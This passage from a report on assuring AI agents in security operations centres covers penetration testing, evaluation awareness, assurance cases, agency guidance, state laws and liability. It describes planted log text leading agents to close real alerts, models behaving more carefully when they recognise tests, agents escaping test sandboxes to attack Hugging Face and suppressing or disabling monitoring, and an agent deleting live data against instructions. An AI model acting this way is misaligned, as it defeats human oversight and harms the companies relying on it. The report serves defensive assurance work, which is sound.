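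They propose a wider definition of success, in which testers penetrate an AI system if they can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats one of its operational purposes. The testers have to state in advance what the attacker can do and know, then show the behaviour and the purpose it defeated. An ordinary wrong answer doesn't count, because the testers didn't cause it. This exclusion keeps the test report from becoming a list of every odd output.

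For the failed-login task, the company might give two testers five days to get the AI system to close an alert about a real password-guessing attack without an analyst seeing it. The testers would know which model the system uses but not its instructions, and they could write only in fields that an outsider controls, such as the username.

Because a model may respond differently each time, testers should repeat any attack that works and report how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, its true success rate is probably between 3% and 38%. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the report to cover the conditions under which the attack works, its effect on operations and a recommended fix.

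A penetration test that finds no way through shows that two skilled people couldn't break in within five days. It doesn't give a miss rate, and a better-funded attacker may have months. The test is still much better evidence than replaying old injection text, because the testers can adapt. They should try to get past the whole system, including the policy layer, not just the model.

### Models that recognise tests

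Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model behaves more carefully when it notices, the test will make it look safer than it is. There is evidence for this concern from the simulated hacking exercises that followed the AI Security Institute's incident, where the Claude models that behaved better also mentioned more often that they might be in a test.

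The Talos experiment in effect measured this ability. On its best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol examined a carefully generated set of company logs and rated its confidence that they were artificial at about 96 out of 100. Talos had asked it to consider the question, so a model working on an ordinary alert might not notice. Still, a SOC that tests its AI on generated logs should assume that a strong model can find signs that they are artificial.

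The best remedy is to mix test cases in with real ones. While the AI still has no authority, a few trusted staff can carry out harmless versions of real attacks on the company's own network, so that the alerts arrive among thousands of others in the normal queue. If the AI escalates 98% of attacks in the laboratory but only 90% of similar ones in the live queue, the company should use the lower figure, whatever the reason for the gap.

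Searching the traces for remarks about testing also helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mistaking a real event for a test matters in security work too, because an AI that has seen many exercises may decide that a real intrusion is another exercise and close the alert.

### Limited authority and retesting

After these steps, the company can give the AI a small amount of real authority. For the failed-login task, the AI might close up to 200 alerts a day, only from ordinary laptops, while analysts recheck a random sample of the closed alerts and the policy layer sends all other alerts to people. The daily limit caps the number of attacks the AI can hide before an audit finds the first one. If several months pass without trouble, the company can raise the limit or add another type of alert. Good results on failed logins don't justify letting the AI close malware alerts,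 since Elastic's scores show how much ability varies between tasks.

Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools should trigger a retest. A newer model can perform worse than an older one. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 7 on Elastic's alert analysis, while Opus 5 scores 9. Small changes to the instructions can also affect results. In the Talos experiment, the threat hunter's median score was 43 and the detection engineer's was 31, with the same models and evidence. Elastic's own SOC reported a jump from 60% to 92% after changing only the information its agents received, and a careless change could presumably cause a similar drop.

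A company can run a few hundred stored cases automatically after any change, and repeat the live running and the penetration test only when the model changes or the agent gets a new tool. Repeating every check after each small edit would be too expensive. The stored cases become less useful over time, because each time the team fixes a failure found with them, it fits the system a little more closely to those cases. The company therefore needs to keep adding new cases and hold some back for major decisions.

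### Claims that can expire

The company now has several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. An assurance case, a method that engineers use for systems such as railways and nuclear plants, sets out in writing how the evidence supports a particular claim. It should also state what would make the company withdraw the claim. For the failed-login task, the main claim might be that the AI can safely close up to 200 alerts a day from ordinary laptops without review. It depends on several smaller ones:

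| Claim | Evidence | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses fewer than 1% of these attacks | No misses in 299 independent attacks, some of them planted in the live queue | The model, instructions or tools change, or new misses push the estimate above 1% |
| Outsiders can't easily make it close a real alert | Two testers failed in five days | Anyone finds a planted text that works, here or at another company |
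| Auditors would notice if it got worse | Auditors caught 18 of 20 planted errors | Audits stop, or auditors miss more planted errors |
| It touches only ordinary laptops | The policy layer rejected every test request about a server | The list of machines is more than a month old |

The last column makes the document more useful than a certificate because, without it, organizations tend to treat a test result from March as current in November, after two model upgrades and a new set of instructions. Each condition also needs a person who checks it and has the power to remove the AI's authority.

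Writing out the case can also expose gaps. The third row is weaker than it looks, because with 18 of 20 planted errors caught, the auditors' true detection rate could be as low as about 68%. The first row measures misses per attack, while the company set its limit in misses per month, so somebody has to check that the two agree. If failed logins account for 60 attack alerts a month, a 1% miss rate would mean about one miss every 50 days. That is within the limit of one a month, but this single type of alert would use up more than half of the limit.

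An assurance case can also become a defense of a decision that managers have already made. It helps to have someone who didn't build the system look for reasons each claim might be false, and to record both the objections and the answers.

The company also has to be able to act when a condition is met. If it withdraws the AI's authority, up to 200 alerts a day go back to the analysts, which at ten minutes each is about four extra shifts. A SOC that has already cut those shifts will be under pressure to keep the AI running even when the evidence no longer supports using it.

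## Who can vouch for these systems, and who answers when they fail?

Most of the evidence in an assurance case comes from the deploying company's own tests. Governments, developers, evaluators and certification bodies can add to it, but most of what they publish describes the model or its developer, and little covers the system the company has built around the model. New state rules require developers to disclose more, but if a SOC agent fails, the loss usually falls first on the company that deployed it.

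### Five classes of risk

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published the guidance on AI agents cited in earlier sections. The National Security Agency and CISA (2026), which protects civilian networks, took part for the United States. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes the document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The guidance is advisory, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

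The agencies sort the risks into five classes. The examples here apply them to a SOC.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An agent that only reads alerts holds an administrator's password |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely | Services check the agent's permissions only when it starts |
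| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | Told to keep servers running, it turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Links between agents and tools spread a failure | One agent invents a finding and the next treats it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system acted | The logs of four agents don't show which one chose the wrong server |

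Structural risk is the least familiar of these. In the agencies' example, a small fault in how agents hand work to each other makes them replan repeatedly, until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept. Eventually an agent picks a malicious outside tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the system. Testing each agent separately would probably not reveal this chain of failures.

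Real failures often belong to several classes. Tenet's attack on Cloudflare, for example, depended on both the agent's behaviour and its broad privileges. The classes therefore work better as a checklist for designers than as categories for counting incidents.

In addition to technical limits, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. They say an uncertain agent should stop and refer the case to a person. They also say companies should rehearse their response to a compromised agent and have policies that state who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The agencies suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the task is worth doing.

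### Can security work be low-risk?

The agencies' strictest recommendation, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, would rule out most SOC work if taken literally.

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security. It also recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expanding autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve.

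The May guidance limits agents to low-risk work, which the July statement presents as a starting point. The two are easier to reconcile if the limit is temporary, and the May guidance does tie its caution to current standards and evaluation methods being immature. It also includes advice on high-stakes actions, such as requiring both agreement between several agents and a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if agents were never to take such actions.

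Some SOC tasks fit both documents reasonably well. An agent that looks up suspicious domains and adds the results to a ticket can do little damage if the company controls where the agent sends data. Closing alerts without review goes beyond the May guidance, so a company that gives an agent this authority should record its reasons. Crowell & Moring recommend this because the record may later help the company show that it considered the known risks.

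### System cards, evaluations, certificates and audits

A buyer will usually encounter four kinds of outside evidence:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The model and some of its safeguards | How the model performs with the buyer's logs and tools |
| Outside evaluation | An independent tester or government institute | Usually the model, sometimes one incident | Anything the tester had no access to |
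| Management-system certificate | A certification body | An organisation's procedures | Whether a particular system gives correct verdicts |
| Audit | An independent auditor | Whatever its scope covers | Everything outside that scope |

A system card is the developer's report on a model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and its known weaknesses. A buyer can use it to rule out a model or decide what to test, but the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results. If a security vendor has built a product on the model, the card doesn't cover the vendor's instructions, tools or policy layer.

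An outside evaluation removes some of that conflict of interest, but the developer may still limit what the evaluator can examine, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research. Some evaluators test models with safeguards switched off, which is a sensible way to measure dangerous abilities but doesn't show how the commercial product behaves. The Five Eyes agencies warn that small changes in wording can affect the results of current agent evaluations. They conclude that such gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", though narrow claims about one task are much easier to test.

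The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. To certify an organisation, an outside body checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up regular reviews. Certification is useful evidence that someone is in charge. But a certified organisation could follow all its procedures and still run a triage agent that misses 40% of attacks, because the standard sets no maximum miss rate.

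An audit examines the company's own deployment only if the company commissions one with that scope. Many suppliers instead offer a SOC 2 report, which covers the supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality and is unrelated to security operations centres. The more thorough version, Type 2, tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. For a SOC agent, a buyer would want an auditor to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts, compare the list of critical servers with the real network, and ask staff to revoke the agent's access and watch them do it.

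System cards and most outside evaluations cover the model, and a supplier's certificate covers the supplier. The only direct evidence about a company's deployment comes from its own tests or from an audit that repeats some of them.

### Unfinished standards

Auditors need standards to audit against, and those for AI agents are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on the security and standardisation of autonomous systems. In May, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the initiative's guidance and standards as still under development. For now, the Five Eyes agencies point companies to NIST's older, more general AI risk framework and its guidance on zero trust, a design in which services check every request regardless of where it comes from.

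The European standards body ETSI has published a more specific document, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The Five Eyes agencies list it among their resources. A buyer can ask a vendor which of these requirements its system meets and what evidence it has. Meeting them makes a system harder to attack or tamper with, but it doesn't establish how often a triage agent is right.

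### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, it took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces its civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publishing a framework for managing risk, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law also protects whistleblowers.

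California's AI transparency law mainly targets developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, they have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The law doesn't require any particular tests. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required extensive testing and, in Fisher Phillips' summary, imposed strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not careless.

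California found that the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but in this attack the agents stole data. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

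Two more laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

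Buyers will be able to read more about the companies that build frontier models, and from 2028 outsiders will have checked some of that information. But the laws regulate developers, so they don't cover a small vendor that builds a triage product on someone else's model, or the company that uses the product. Incident reports go to the state, which has no duty to warn a particular SOC. In California, a wrongly closed alert that lets an intruder steal customer data would probably not count as a critical safety incident, for the same reason that the attack on Hugging Face didn't.

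### From the developer to the analyst who clicked

Suppose a vendor builds a triage product on a hosted frontier model. Text planted in a log leads the product to recommend isolating a healthy payment server. An analyst approves, and the outage costs the company $200,000.

The developer sold access to the vendor, so it may have no contract with the company. It can also argue that it never promised a model immune to planted text. Its position is much weaker if it hid a serious flaw or described safeguards that didn't work as claimed.

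The vendor chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which evidence to show it. The company has a stronger claim against the vendor if the vendor left out well-known precautions or advertised protection the product lacked. The vendor will reply that the product only made a recommendation and that the company's own analyst approved it.

The company gave the product access to the payment server and decided that one person's approval was enough. It will usually be responsible to its own customers, whatever it can later recover from the vendor. An employer is also generally responsible for mistakes its staff make at work, so the analyst is unlikely to pay for the outage but may well lose their job over it. That would often be unfair, since an analyst who sees only a convincing summary and an approval button has little chance of spotting the mistake. Disciplining the analyst also leaves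 the weak control in place.

Crowell & Moring describe a real case with the same problem. A technology company's founder disclosed that its AI agent had deleted live data while trying to fix a fault, despite instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. The agent broke a rule, but someone had also given it access to delete the data.

Responsibility for a missed attack is even harder to establish. The company would have to show that the product received the alert and closed it, and that an analyst who saw the alert would have stopped the intruder in time. The Five Eyes agencies recommend assigning responsibility for errors in advance, but they don't suggest how a court should divide a loss between companies.

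### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California is testing how far a developer is responsible for what its agents do. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms or endangers the public.

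The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in an environment they could escape. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also calls OpenAI's public assurances about secure sandboxes and constant monitoring misleading. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents.

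OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The company says it will keep working with the attorney general's office.

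Similar incidents at other labs help OpenAI only a little. They suggest that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but they could also suggest that the danger was easy to foresee. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the industry may have understood the problem less well before then. The stronger part of the state's case is specific to OpenAI. If staff saw agents misusing outside services weeks before the attack and testing continued, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected worse. The figure of 80 is less informative without a definition of losing control or the total number of tests.

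The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and the profits from the practices it considers unlawful. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. The order to change practices probably matters more than these penalties.

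The case is about experiments that ran without the safeguards customers get, so a ruling wouldn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent isolates the wrong server. It could still affect buyers, because if a court treats inaccurate claims about monitoring as deceptive, developers will have more reason to check their system cards, though they may also promise less. Boone also reports a detail from the complaint that is relevant to SOCs. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

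### Contracts, notices and logs

Because the law leaves so much open, a company has to settle most of these matters in its contracts. An ordinary security clause requires notice of a data breach, but a triage agent can fail without causing a breach. The contract should also require notice when the vendor discovers that the product has wrongly closed alerts about real attacks, when an attack using planted text has succeeded against another customer, and when an agent has acted outside its permissions.

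The deadline matters as much as the definition. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the vendor and the vendor has another 72 to tell the company, a warning could take six days to arrive. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent would judge about 60,000 alerts before then. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the company can reasonably ask for notice within a day, even if the vendor can't yet explain the cause.

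The company also needs its own copy of the traces, because after a serious failure the vendor may be its opponent in court. Public authorities have had to press for records too. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Whether or not the court agrees, a customer with no contractual right to the traces would be in a much weaker position than a state with a subpoena.

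A clause proposed for US government contracts would require AI suppliers to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, according to Crowell & Moring. That is a useful minimum, but it may be too short if the 90 days start when the incident happens. Anthropic found one of its incidents seven months after it happened. Uber's 13-month retention period would have covered that delay, but it means storing more sensitive data for longer.

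The company should compare the vendor's liability limit with its own likely losses. Software vendors often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the product costs $100,000 a year and a missed intrusion costs $500,000, the company would bear at least $400,000 even if the vendor accepted all the blame. It can negotiate a higher limit or buy insurance, after checking that the policy covers losses caused by an AI system's decisions. If it can't get either, it should consider the uncovered loss when deciding how much authority to give the agent.
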